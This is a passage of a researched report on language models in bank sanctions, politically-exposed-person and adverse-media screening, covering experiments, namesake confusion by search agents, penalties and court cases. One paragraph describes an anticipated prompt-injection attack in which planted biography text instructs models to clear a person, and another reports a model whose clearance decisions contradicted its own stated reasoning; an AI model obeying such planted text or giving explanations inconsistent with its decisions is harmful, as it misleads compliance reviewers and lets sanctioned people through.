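| | Listed people wrongly cleared (of 1,097) | Innocent customers escalated (of 1,653 with an alert) | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | 298 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 206 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 86 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 7 | 0.6 |

Gemma escalated 98% fewer innocent customers than the date rule. But the models wrongly cleared 1.6% to 2.2% of the listed people who had an alert, while the date rule cleared none. A stricter rule that escalated only exact birth-date matches missed 49% of listed people because half of them had a small discrepancy in their birth date.

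### The error that reversed the safety result

Huyut registered the hypotheses and tests before running the models, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. All three models passed the safety test, which required the data to show, with 95% confidence intervals, that a model's rate of missed matches was less than two percentage points above the date rule's.

However, the date rule itself appeared to miss 1.8% of listed people because the program that created the customers had given them conflicting birth dates, which Huyut had not intended. To make a small discrepancy, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day, and if the result was 0 or above 28, it used 18 instead. Someone listed as born on the 30th could therefore become a customer born on the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict.

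The fault affected 21 customers, 20 of whom had an alert. The date rule cleared all 20, as the policy required, but the analysis counted them as missed matches. DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20, and Qwen escalated 19. The analysis counted these escalations as correct, although they violated the policy.

Without these customers, the date rule missed nobody and no model passed. The upper ends of the confidence intervals were 2.5 percentage points above the rule for Gemma, 2.9 for DeepSeek and 3.2 for Qwen. The experiment therefore can't rule out a gap of more than two points for any of them, although the best estimates for Gemma and DeepSeek are below that. Huyut removed the faulty customers after seeing the results and did not create replacements, so the corrected analysis is less reliable than a new experiment. It is still much better evidence than the original result, which depended on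 the mistake.

### Different models, different mistakes

DeepSeek wrongly cleared 21 listed people. In 18 of these cases, it treated a small date discrepancy as a conflict, although the policy prohibited this. Gemma made 17 mistakes, and in 11 of them it treated a reordered or mistyped name as a different name.

In 17 of its 24 mistakes, Qwen assessed both the name and the date as compatible with the list entry but still cleared the customer. A supervisor who read only the explanation would have seen a correct analysis and might not have noticed that the decision contradicted it. Because the models gave their name and date assessments in separate fields, software can easily catch this kind of error by blocking any clearance that neither assessment supports.

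Each of the three models correctly described the relationship between the birth dates in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts. This accuracy is high for a language model but poor for a task that ordinary software can do without error.

### Listed people who never cause an alert

The largest losses happened before the models saw anything. Of the 1,200 customers who represented listed people, 83 produced no alert for their own list entry, several times as many as any model wrongly cleared. Nearly all of them had Turkish spellings:

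| How the listed person's name appeared | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 100% | 100% |
| Alias | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered name or missing part | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic name | 69% | 74% |

Embeddings represent each name as a list of numbers, so that software can find similar names in different alphabets. They helped more with Cyrillic names, probably because the sanctions lists often include the original spelling. Even with embeddings, the search missed about a quarter of the people with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. A bank with many customers with such names would gain more from better name search than from a better model for reading alerts.

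The overall recall of 93.1% is a poor guide to recall at any particular bank, because Huyut used the same number of customers for each kind of name change. Recall would be higher at a bank whose customers mostly use the spelling on the list, and could be lower at one that serves many people with transliterated names.

### Leaving the dates to a rule

Huyut suggests combining the two approaches. Ordinary software would compare the birth dates, and the language model would judge only the names. The model could clear someone based on the name only if it was confident and the two names were not close transliterations of each other. A human reviewer would handle every other doubt about a name.

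Huyut did not test this hybrid, but the models' mistakes give a rough idea of its effect. If the models' judgments about names stayed the same and software handled everything else, about 3 of DeepSeek's missed matches, 1 of Qwen's and 11 of Gemma's would remain. That is between 0.1% and 1% of the listed people with an alert. The true numbers could be higher, because a model that wrongly cleared someone because of the date might also have misjudged the name.

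The date rule worked perfectly partly because every list entry had a birth date and every customer record had a complete one. The FCA found missing birth dates and placeholder values in firms' records. The rule would be unable to clear a customer whose birth date was missing, which is safe but creates work. A placeholder such as 1 January 1900 would conflict with almost any list entry, so the rule would clear a listed person. A bank would have to find such values and treat them as missing before it could trust the rule.

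The saving in work may also be smaller at a real bank. The innocent customers whom the date rule escalated had surnames similar to those of listed people, and Huyut had deliberately given them the same birth dates. This tests whether a model can tell surnames apart, but only about one stranger in 20,000 would share a listed person's full birth date by chance. Where full dates are available, a date rule would therefore clear nearly all false alerts, leaving little for a language model to do. The model would be more useful when the list gives only a birth year. Huyut excluded entries with no date, where comparing names could not distinguish two people with the same name.

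### Applying the results to real customers

The three studies tested different tasks, and true matches were far more common in all of them than in the records of the UAE's banks:

| | Allen and Hatfield | Smith and colleagues | Huyut |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the models compared | two names or two addresses | two records from public sources | a customer record and a list entry |
| Are people included? | no | yes, in 38% of pairs | yes, only people |
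| Share of true matches | 50% of pairs | 77% of pairs | about 40% of customers with an alert |
| Where the cases came from | real names, with variants by GPT-4o | real records | invented customers and a real list |

Models shouldn't be ranked across these studies, because the test cases differed in difficulty. For 10,000 alerts with 100 true matches, Gemma's error rates in Huyut's experiment would leave 98 true matches and about 42 false ones to check, while GPT-4o's rates from OpenSanctions Pairs would leave 99 true and 386 false. But many of Huyut's innocent customers had birth dates at least five years from the listed one, which makes them easy to clear. The non-matches in OpenSanctions Pairs had enough in common to need an analyst's attention, and some of the records contained few details.

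The evidence that models can reduce needless work is fairly strong, because all three studies found it with different data and different conventional methods. How much they would reduce it at a bank is much less certain. It is also less clear whether models miss more listed people than conventional methods do, since they detected more true matches in the Federal Reserve staff study and fewer in Huyut's corrected analysis. This difference makes sense because Allen and Hatfield compared the models with software that was poor at recognising variants, while Huyut compared them with a rule that escalated every customer unless the dates conflicted.

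The models in these studies are also not the strongest available. Huyut tested recent but moderately sized models with reasoning turned off. Larger models, or ones that reason before answering, might make fewer mistakes. In OpenSanctions Pairs, however, the newer GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly worse than GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed far more true matches than either.

None of the three studies tested human reviewers on the same alerts, so a bank that learns a model clears 2% of listed people can't tell whether its own staff do better or worse.

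## What goes wrong when a model searches the web and writes the report?

A model that researches a customer on the web has to find the records itself, decide which of them concern the right person, and write the report, whereas a model that compares a customer with a list entry gets both records from the screening software. Search removes most of the facts that closed-book models invent, but it also brings in true facts about other people. If the model attributes those facts to the customer, the report can be badly wrong even though nothing in it was invented.

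### What search fixes

Search makes a model much more accurate when the person has a public record. From memory, o3 got 33% of OpenAI's PersonQA questions wrong. With a browser, it got 96.6% right and 2.4% wrong, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out long web searches by itself, got 94.3% right and 4.3% wrong.

But PersonQA asks about publicly available facts, so a search normally has something to find. The name is probably a good search term too, since a person with an encyclopedia entry tends to dominate the results. A private customer with a common name is much harder to find. Suppose again that the web holds fifty reports about the Anton Velichkin whom police arrested in 2019 and one page about the dental technician. If a search engine returned ten of these 51 pages at random, all ten would be about the arrested man about 80%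 of the time. Real search engines favour prominent pages, so the technician's page would probably appear even less often.

### From a name to a risk rating

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an open-source agent that works in roughly these steps, each of which can introduce its own error.

1. **Query.** The agent sends the customer's name to a search engine, perhaps with a birth date or employer. It may miss other spellings and other languages.
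2. **Retrieval.** It opens the top results (ten, in their tests) and extracts the text. An article in eleventh place never reaches the model, and neither does a page that fails to load.
3. **Identity.** The model judges whether each page describes the right person. It may keep a namesake's page or reject one that transliterates the customer's name differently.
4. **Extraction.** The software cuts each page into chunks of up to 1,000 tokens and gives the model those that seem most relevant to a question. The model may attribute an act to the wrong person, or see the chunk with the charge and not the one with the acquittal.
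5. **Scoring.** The model rates how negative and how risky the content is. Ten newspapers that copied one agency report can look like ten pieces of evidence.
6. **Writing.** The model gives a final score and a summary. It may merge two people, or present a failed search as a clean record.

Later steps rarely correct a mistake about identity. *Time and Space* (2026), a paper on software that keeps long-term records for a user, notes that a wrong link looks just like a correct one once the software has recorded it. It recommends keeping several candidates open until there is evidence to distinguish them. A bank that rescreens its customers faces the same danger, because next year's model may read this year's report as background.

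### A false report made of true sentences

Suppose the second Anton Velichkin was a hospital purchasing manager, and a court convicted him of bribery in 2021. A model searches for the bank's applicant and writes five sentences, each with a link to its source:

| Sentence in the report | Source | Whom the source describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anton Velichkin was born in Riga in 1986. | professional register | the applicant |
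| He is a dental technician. | dental laboratory's website | the applicant |
| Police arrested Velichkin in 2019 over hospital contracts. | newspaper | the namesake |
| A court convicted him of bribery in 2021. | court notice | the namesake |
| He now lives in Chicago. | dental laboratory's website | the applicant |

All five links work, and each page supports its sentence about *an* Anton Velichkin. A reviewer who checked them one by one would approve a report that calls an innocent man a criminal. (Two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech, as Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, notes.)

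Chiang and Lee (2024) showed in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that models can combine facts about different people with the same name into one biography. They took 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia, and asked models to write a biography for each name, citing five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with an American football coach's year of death.

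FActScore, the biography test from an earlier section, checks each claim separately, so it gave this biography 100%. For a stricter score, Chiang and Lee group the claims a reader would take to be about one person, find the real person who fits the group best, and check every claim against that person's page alone. The Velichkin report would score 60% by this method, since three of its five sentences are true of the applicant. Even that score makes the report look better than it is, because the two false sentences are the only ones that would affect the bank's decision.

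Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| | Claims true of someone with the name | Claims true of the person described | Apparent subjects per text | Real people per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person it found. Llama's texts nearly always seemed to describe one person but used details about 1.7 people on average. Llama scored higher than Tulu when each claim was scored separately, because it copied more from its sources, but lower when all the claims had to be about the same person.

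These models are long out of date, and current ones presumably merge people less often. But the task was easier than a bank's, because Wikipedia's titles often separate namesakes with a label such as "(swimmer)" and newspapers don't. OpenAI's figure of 1.0% wrong claims for GPT-5's biographies with search has the same scoring problem, because it comes from a similar check of individual claims. The grader was given up to ten claims at a time, so it may have detected obvious contradictions, but a plausible mixture of two people could still have passed.

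Developers can make such mixtures less likely by adding identifying details to the name stored with each fact. In an example from *DeepRefine* (2026), software replaces "Ray Taylor" in its database with "Ray Taylor (1888-12-01 to 1952-02-15)", so that facts about a later Ray Taylor don't end up in the same entry. This works only if the source gives dates.

### Searching on instead of asking

When search results describe two people with the same name, a model can write about both, find out which one the user means, or just pick one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) recommends writing about both when the question is ambiguous. For example, if the pages cover Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the professor, the model should give an answer for each.

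*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,600 questions, half of which contained a name with several meanings, such as a title shared by more than one film. Models could search Wikipedia and had to give every correct answer for every meaning. GPT-5 gave exactly the right set of answers for 13% of the ambiguous questions and 21% of the others. The ambiguous questions needed fewer steps on average, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gap. Most of the answers models gave were correct, with precision typically above 70%, but they missed many others. In due diligence, such an omission could leave the reader unaware that a namesake exists.

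Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested whether agents ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. They wrote 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, with an average of 2.2 ambiguities each. At any point an agent could search, answer, or ask a simulated user for a clue. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly and asked for a clue less than once per question on average. Searching repeatedly instead of asking often did worse than simply guessing.

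The models were much better at writing clarifying questions than at noticing when they needed to ask one. Depending on the model, 79% to 95% of these questions counted as accurate in the test. An instruction to watch for ambiguity raised the average score of ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 40.8% to 53.1%, but Claude Opus 4.7's slipped from 39.8% to 38.9%, so a bank can't assume that such an instruction will help the model it uses.

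Getting better at search may not make models better at handling ambiguous questions. *InteractComp* (2025), a similar test with 210 questions, found that models' search performance improved sevenfold over 15 months while their ability to resolve ambiguity by interacting with the user stagnated. Neither test focuses on people, and newer models may do better.

A developer can also take the decision away from the agent. *mimeo* (2026) describes a system that collects an expert's published work. Before the main search, the system runs one web search and asks a model whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user must choose a candidate, and the program stops if no user is present. A bank could do the same, usually with better information, since it already holds the customer's birth date and address.

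### Witnesses, victims and acquitted defendants

A report can identify the right person and still misstate their role. Crime articles name witnesses, victims, lawyers and whistleblowers alongside the accused, often in the same sentence as the offence. Suppose an article reads: "Prosecutors charged Pavel Velichkin with taking bribes. His brother, Anton Velichkin, had alerted the police. Velichkin received a four-year sentence." A careful reader would understand that Pavel went to prison, but a model's report on Anton could attribute the sentence to him.

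Software may mix up the brothers. *CORE-KG* (2025) describes a system that extracts people and their connections from documents about human smuggling. When two people share a surname, it instructs the model to assign an unclear mention to whichever of them the text most recently named in full, unless the context clearly points elsewhere. In the article about the brothers, that default would attribute the prison sentence to the whistleblower. The context should prevent this, but only if the model uses it, and the error would be hard to spot in a database that keeps only "Anton Velichkin: four-year sentence".

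The compliance industry knows about this problem. For example, the vendor Castellum.AI lists a "Victim-Bystander Analysis" among its product's functions on the page *Scale Adverse Media Alert Resolution*. None of the studies discussed here measures how often models confuse roles, so a bank would have to test this on its own cases.

A report can also mislead when every fact in it is true of the right person, if it includes a charge but omits the acquittal. Newspapers often cover an arrest more heavily than the end of a case. If forty articles report a charge and three report the acquittal, a random sample of ten would miss the acquittal 44% of the time. The agent that Chernakov and colleagues built also gives old and new articles equal weight, which they list as a limitation. Even if it retrieved one article about the acquittal, nine about the charge could outweigh it in an average. A simple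 precaution is to search separately for the outcome of any case the agent finds, using the court's name and the year.

### Leading queries and empty results

An analyst who suspects fraud may search for "Anton Velichkin fraud conviction". If the applicant is innocent, pages about him don't contain "fraud" or "conviction", so the query favours pages about namesakes with criminal records. The wording can also affect how the model reads the results, since models sometimes accept a false premise even without searching. Adding his occupation, "dental technician", would remove many namesakes, but it would also hide a conviction from an earlier career. It is safer to run both searches and record which one found each page.

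Citations can expose a claim that its source doesn't support, but they may not reveal that the sources describe different people. If the report states that a court convicted Velichkin and links to an article about his arrest, a reviewer who opens the link can see that the article doesn't support the sentence. In the five-sentence report, the linked pages supported every sentence, and a reviewer would have needed a birth date or a photograph to discover that two of the sentences were about another man. Chiang and Lee found that the usual measure of citation quality also misses this error, because it tests whether the cited page supports the text, not whether all the pages describe the same person.

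A bank learns little from a search that finds nothing if the search was likely to miss adverse coverage. Suppose 2% of a bank's customers have serious adverse coverage. If the search would identify 60% of those customers and never wrongly flags anyone else, the chance that a customer with no findings has such coverage falls to 0.8%. If it would identify only 10%, perhaps because the coverage is in Latvian and the agent searched in English, the chance falls only to 1.8%. The model could write "no adverse media identified" in both cases.

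Agents are also bad at judging when they have searched enough. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a test of research agents, describes knowing when to stop as perhaps the most critical skill for exhaustive searches, since nothing on the web signals that a search is complete. A useful report would therefore state which spellings, languages and sources the agent tried and which pages failed to load.

The person being screened may also have influenced the search results. OpenSanctions notes that public-relations firms have edited the Wikipedia pages of politicians and billionaires. It expects that someone will eventually plant a sentence such as "Minister X has never been involved in any money laundering" in an official biography as an instruction for models to follow. OpenSanctions relies mainly on parliamentary and government pages and enforcement notices for its own data, and keeps a link to every source.

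### Average scores for four groups

Chernakov and colleagues tested their agent on people from four groups. The low-risk group consisted of computer scientists who publish a great deal. The others came from OpenSanctions' data on PEPs, from financial regulators' watchlists, and from the US sanctions list. For each name, the agent answered three questions about every page and then produced a score from 0 to 1 for how risky it would be to do business with the person. The table shows the average scores:

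| | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| PEPs | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| Regulators' watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Sanctioned people | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

All three models clearly separated the computer scientists from the sanctioned people. This was fairly easy, because searches for prolific researchers return mostly their own papers, leaving little room for results about a criminal with the same name, and searches for sanctioned people probably return the sanctions announcement. Bank customers with a common name and little public record are unlike either group.

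The scores for the watchlists are harder to interpret. Regulators had warned investors about the people on these lists, or had penalised or banned them, yet their scores averaged only about 0.17. The agent may have considered the offences minor, failed to find them, or found pages about other people. We can't tell which from the averages, because Chernakov and colleagues did not report how many people they tested or how often the agent was wrong about an individual.

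The default identity question is a more serious weakness. It asks how confident the model is that a page "describes a person named" Anton Velichkin. A page about the convicted purchasing manager should get the highest score, because he has that name. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may merge people who share a name, and they suggest adding birth dates or affiliations, which the software can accept.

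A better question alone would not be enough, because the agent averages the scores for each question separately across all the pages. Suppose five pages describe the customer and score 1 for identity, while five describe a namesake and score 0. Five of the ten pages are hostile and score 0.9 for negativity, and the rest score 0. The averages are 0.5 for identity and 0.45 for negativity whether the hostile pages are about the customer or the namesake. Multiplying each page's two scores before averaging would give 0.45 if the hostile pages are about the customer and 0 if they are about the namesake. The model that writes the final verdict receives the scores for each page, so it could work out which person the hostile pages describe, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

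### Giving an office-holder's status to a namesake

A search for PEPs can also confuse two people with the same name, even when neither is accused of anything. If the model finds the biography of a deputy minister who shares the customer's name, the report may list the customer as the deputy minister. Official biographies often give no more than a birth year, so the model may have no full birth date to compare. Sources can also be out of date. OpenSanctions warns its models about this in the CIA's list of world leaders. A report may therefore give the customer an office that the namesake no longer holds.

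An example from ARIA, a name-screening system at the payment service TikTok Pay, shows how easily a rule can spread this error. ARIA compares a customer's details with a watchlist entry, without searching the web, and checks its own reasoning. When its confidence is moderate or low, it sends questions to a human expert. It then stores the expert's answer as a dated rule for later cases and retires older rules that conflict with it. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a fictional customer, Siti Aishah binti Hamid, a Malaysian born on 12 May 1985. The watchlist contains a Malaysian PEP called Aishah Hamid, alias Siti Hamid, born in May 1985.

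The expert in the example declares a match and adds that, for this level of PEP, the month and year of birth are enough if the name and nationality fit. Suppose 5,000 Malaysian women have names that fit the entry. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 55 years, or 660 months, about eight were born in any given month, and at most one is the official. ARIA would store the expert's rule and apply it to the other women.

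He and colleagues also tested ARIA on 11,846 real cases in the order in which they arrived, of which 156 were true matches. They measured how many matches and non-matches the system identified correctly, from which the following numbers can be calculated:

| System (all using GPT-4o) | True matches missed (of 156) | False matches (of 11,690 non-matches) | Share of declared matches that were true |
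|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance from experts | 46 | about 4,050 | 2.6% |
| ARIA, up to 1,000 questions to experts | 17 | about 2,310 | 5.7% |
| ARIA, no limit (3,121 questions) | 9 | about 1,390 | 9.6% |

Expert guidance helped a great deal, but even the best version would have wrongly labelled about one in eight non-matches as matches. A match at TikTok Pay typically prevents the customer from opening an account. Since this version could request guidance whenever its confidence was low, it probably made most of its remaining mistakes with high confidence.

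Without guidance, GPT-4o did much worse at TikTok Pay than on OpenSanctions Pairs, discussed in the previous section. On OpenSanctions Pairs, it found 99.1% of the true matches and wrongly matched about 3.9% of the non-matches. At TikTok Pay, it found 70.5% and wrongly matched 34.6%. Part of the difference probably comes from company rules that the model did not know, and part from incomplete customer details. The company's own experts score 100%, presumably because their decisions served as the correct answers. They took about 12 minutes per case, compared with 25 seconds for ARIA with unlimited questions.

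## What do a false match and a missed match cost, and who pays?

A false match generally harms the customer, while a missed match exposes the firm to penalties and can harm people who have never dealt with it. Most of the customers whom ARIA wrongly matched would have been unable to open an account at TikTok Pay. The true matches it missed could have opened one, and the company would have been accountable. If a language model wrote the false claim, it is unclear whether the model's developer, the bank or nobody has to compensate the customer.

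### The price of a missed match

A firm can break US sanctions law without knowing it. Most US sanctions programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and its civil penalties follow what lawyers call strict liability, meaning OFAC doesn't have to prove that the firm knew whom it was dealing with. Under a regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces, the civil penalty can be up to $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties require a wilful breach and go up to a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

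OFAC raised the penalty limit from $368,136 to $377,700 in January 2025. Agencies normally adjust such limits for inflation every year, but a government shutdown left them without price data for October 2025. The White House budget office (OMB) therefore cancelled the 2026 increase in a memo, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that agencies keep using the 2025 amounts.

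Suppose a model wrongly clears Anton Velitchkin, the invented arms broker on the sanctions list, and the bank then processes a $5,000 payment for him. The maximum penalty per violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Here it is $377,700, about 75 times the payment, because a transaction's value raises the maximum only above $188,850. If he received the same $5,000 in ten instalments, OFAC could count ten violations, with a combined maximum of almost $3.8 million.

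Settlements are usually far below the maximum penalty. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in February that IMG Academy, a sports boarding school in Florida, had agreed to pay $1.72 million for 89 apparent violations, or about $19,300 each. The school had signed tuition agreements with sanctioned people tied to a Mexican drug cartel and processed their payments. According to Mondaq's *OFAC Enforcement Update*, the school had their full names, which matched entries on the list, and invoiced them by name, but it did no sanctions screening. OFAC considered this reckless but not egregious.

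A firm can also miss a listed customer despite screening. According to OFAC's 2019 enforcement notice on Apple, the company's software failed to match a Slovenian app developer, recorded in Apple's system as "SIS DOO", with the list entry "SIS d.o.o." (the abbreviation is the local equivalent of "Ltd"). Apple paid $466,912 to settle. A language model would probably have matched the two names, but so would ordinary software that standardised company abbreviations, as Allen and Hatfield's did.

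The UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) penalised a bank whose sanctions check missed a sanctioned customer because of a variation in the person's name. According to BCLP's *New OFSI Decision Gives Best Guidance Yet on Sanctions Due Diligence*, the variation matched an entry on a commercial PEP list that the bank's parent company used, and staff then identified the customer through a manual search for adverse media. OFSI halved the penalty because the parent company reported the breaches, but it criticised the bank for having no clear procedure for escalating possible matches. If a model had cleared the PEP alert as harmless, the breaches might have continued for much longer.

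Efforts to spare innocent customers can cause missed matches. Many firms keep a list of known false alerts so that a customer who shares a sanctioned person's name doesn't trigger the same alert every month. But a customer whom a bank rightly cleared in 2024 could be on the sanctions list by 2026. According to BCLP, OFAC advises firms to review these lists regularly and not to let an old entry suppress an alert caused by a change to the sanctions list.

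### A car buyer with the wrong name

In 2011, a dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after receiving a credit report that linked him to a "terrorist list", so his wife bought the car in her own name, according to PastPaperHero's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. Ramirez later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

The alert came from TransUnion, a large American credit-reporting agency. For an extra fee, its software compared each consumer's name with OFAC's list and added a "potential match" to the credit report if the first and last names agreed. At that time it compared nothing else, according to the Supreme Court's opinion, as reproduced by Severson & Werson. As the earlier calculation showed, a common name alone is weak evidence of a match, and a conflicting birth date makes a match very unlikely. Lenders and credit agencies routinely hold birth dates, so TransUnion could have prevented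 much of the harm by comparing those too.

When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent him a copy that left out the alert, and told him about the potential match in a separate letter. He sued on behalf of the 8,185 people to whom the company had sent such a letter during a seven-month period. After an appeal, the damages were about $40 million (Crowell & Moring, *U.S. Supreme Court Reverses Class Action Award Against TransUnion*, 2021), or about $4,900 per person.

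The Supreme Court reversed the award in 2021. To have standing to claim damages in a federal court, a person must show a concrete injury as well as a breach of the law. TransUnion had sent reports containing the alert to outside businesses for only 1,853 members of the class, including Ramirez, according to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. For the other 6,332, or 77%, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's files. The court held that a risk of harm that never materialised was not "a concrete injury", in the words of Troutman Pepper's *Supreme Court Decision* (2021). It compared the unsent alerts to a defamatory letter left in the writer's desk drawer.

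TransUnion argued that, for the 1,853 people, "potential match" was at worst misleading, not false. The court rejected this defence because telling a business that a customer may be a terrorist does much the same damage as saying that the customer is one. The wording "may be the Anton Velichkin arrested in 2019" in a model's output is the same kind of hedge.

The distinction between sent and unsent alerts is hard to apply to a bank. TransUnion sold reports to others, whereas a bank both writes the file and acts on it. If a false sentence only stays in Velichkin's file, he is in a similar position to the 6,332 people whose alerts were not sent. If the bank refuses him an account because of the sentence, his injury is more concrete, even though the bank sent the text to no one. He would still need a law that gives him a claim, and he would have to find out why the bank refused him.

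In *Fernandez v. RentGrow* (2024), a tenant-screening company had sent a property manager a report that wrongly suggested a rental applicant might be on OFAC's list. A federal appeals court held that the applicant lacked standing to sue because there was no evidence that anyone at the property manager had read and understood that part of the report. Courts have yet to settle whether an applicant would have standing if the only reader were a language model that then rejected the application.

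### Commercial databases and refused accounts

World-Check is a commercial database of sanctioned people, PEPs and others whom its compilers consider risky, and many banks use it for screening. In 2014 HSBC told the Finsbury Park Mosque in London that it would close the mosque's account because it fell outside the bank's "risk appetite". The mosque later learned that World-Check had listed it under "terrorism". The entry relied on old associations with the preacher Abu Hamza, although new trustees had taken over in 2005. In 2017 Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, apologised in the High Court and paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs.

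HSBC did not publicly attribute the closure to the database, so the connection is an inference. Even if the inference is wrong, a customer in this position has a serious problem, because the next bank may well use the same database. An error in a shared source can affect someone's accounts at several banks, not just at one, as an error in a single bank's own file would. The same could happen if several banks relied on one language model and it made the same mistake about the same person each time.

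The evidence about PEPs is more reassuring, at least in Britain. The FCA reviewed firms' treatment of domestic PEPs in 2024, after politicians complained that banks were refusing accounts to them and their relatives. It found that most firms did not subject PEPs to excessive checks and that none of those it reviewed would refuse an account solely because of PEP status. But some firms defined PEPs or their associates too broadly, or were slow to change a customer's status after the person left office. Both faults extend the burden of checks that the FATF standard did not intend as a punishment. A language model could easily repeat them if its prompt defined a PEP loosely or its sources were out of date.

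Governments can reduce false alerts by improving the lists. Willkie (2026) reported that in July 2026 OFAC removed 84 entries, including those for dead people, defunct companies and targets from more than 20 years ago whose entries had too little identifying information for effective screening. OFAC also improved the details in 22 other entries and resolved 18 sets of duplicates. An entry with little more than a common name is unlikely to help a bank find the target, but it produces alerts about everyone who shares the name.

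### Whose names match most often?

People whose names resemble those on the lists will trigger more alerts. Suppose a sanctions list has 2,000 entries with names typical of one group of customers and 100 with names typical of another. Suppose also that a customer in either group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing a name with any particular entry from their own group. About 2% of innocent customers in the first group would then match some entry, compared with 0.1% in the second. The software would apply the same rule to both groups, but members of the first would be 20 times more likely to have to prove who they are.

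The difference grows if a group has fewer distinct names, or if transliteration gives several names the same spelling. "Zhang Wei" can be the spelling of several different Chinese names. But the problem can also arise without transliteration, as it did for Ramirez, whose name is Spanish.

Comparing birth dates removes much of this inequality when both records include a full date. It helps less with customers from places where birth registration is incomplete and placeholder dates such as 1 January are common. The customers who most need evidence beyond their name to clear them may therefore have the least reliable birth dates.

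Good direct measurements of the inequality are hard to find. The screening experiments described earlier were not designed to compare false matches by the origin of a name. Huyut measured missed matches, and most of the listed people whom fuzzy matching failed to find had Turkish spellings of Arabic names. A bank could find more of them by loosening the search, but this would also raise more alerts about innocent customers with Arabic names. A poor method for comparing these names therefore misses more listed people and flags more innocent ones at any given setting. Better transliteration would reduce both errors, whereas changing the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

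### What the firm's accounts leave out

Suppose a bank expects to earn $200 from Velichkin's account. It loses that amount if it refuses him by mistake, but it could owe a penalty of up to $377,700 if it mistakenly accepts a sanctioned man. On these figures, a bank that counted only its own money would turn away almost 1,900 innocent customers to avoid one maximum penalty.

That calculation leaves out Velichkin's losses. He may be unable to receive his wages or pay rent, and he may spend weeks looking for documents to prove that he is not someone else. Other banks may ask whether anyone has ever refused him an account. He is also unlikely to get compensation from the bank, because refusal letters often give no reason. US law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, and protects it from liability to the customer for filing one.

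A good objection to this argument is that a missed match harms outsiders too. A payment to an arms broker can help arm a militia, whose victims aren't the bank's customers either. The maximum penalty is the same whether $5,000 pays for school fees or explosives, so the penalty doesn't measure that harm any better than the lost $200 measures the harm to Velichkin. A firm's costs therefore understate the harm from both errors, and the penalty figures alone can't show which harm is understated more.

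The reply is strongest for sanctions and weaker for the other two checks. A bank may keep a PEP as a customer, so missing one usually does less immediate damage than paying a sanctioned arms broker. An old newspaper report of a minor offence may reveal no present danger at all. Even for sanctions, turning away Velichkin does nothing to stop Velitchkin. The bank faces a real trade-off only where it can't tell the two men apart, and often it could do so by asking for a document or comparing a date. (The next section uses the costs of both errors to work out when such a check is worthwhile.)

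### American courts and invented accusations

Suing for defamation is one possible remedy when a model invents an accusation. The claimant must usually show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about them to another person, and was at fault in doing so. To establish fault in the United States, public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals like Velichkin generally need to prove only negligence.

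*Walters v. OpenAI* appears to have been the first lawsuit over a chatbot's allegedly defamatory output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and ChatGPT wrongly replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025).

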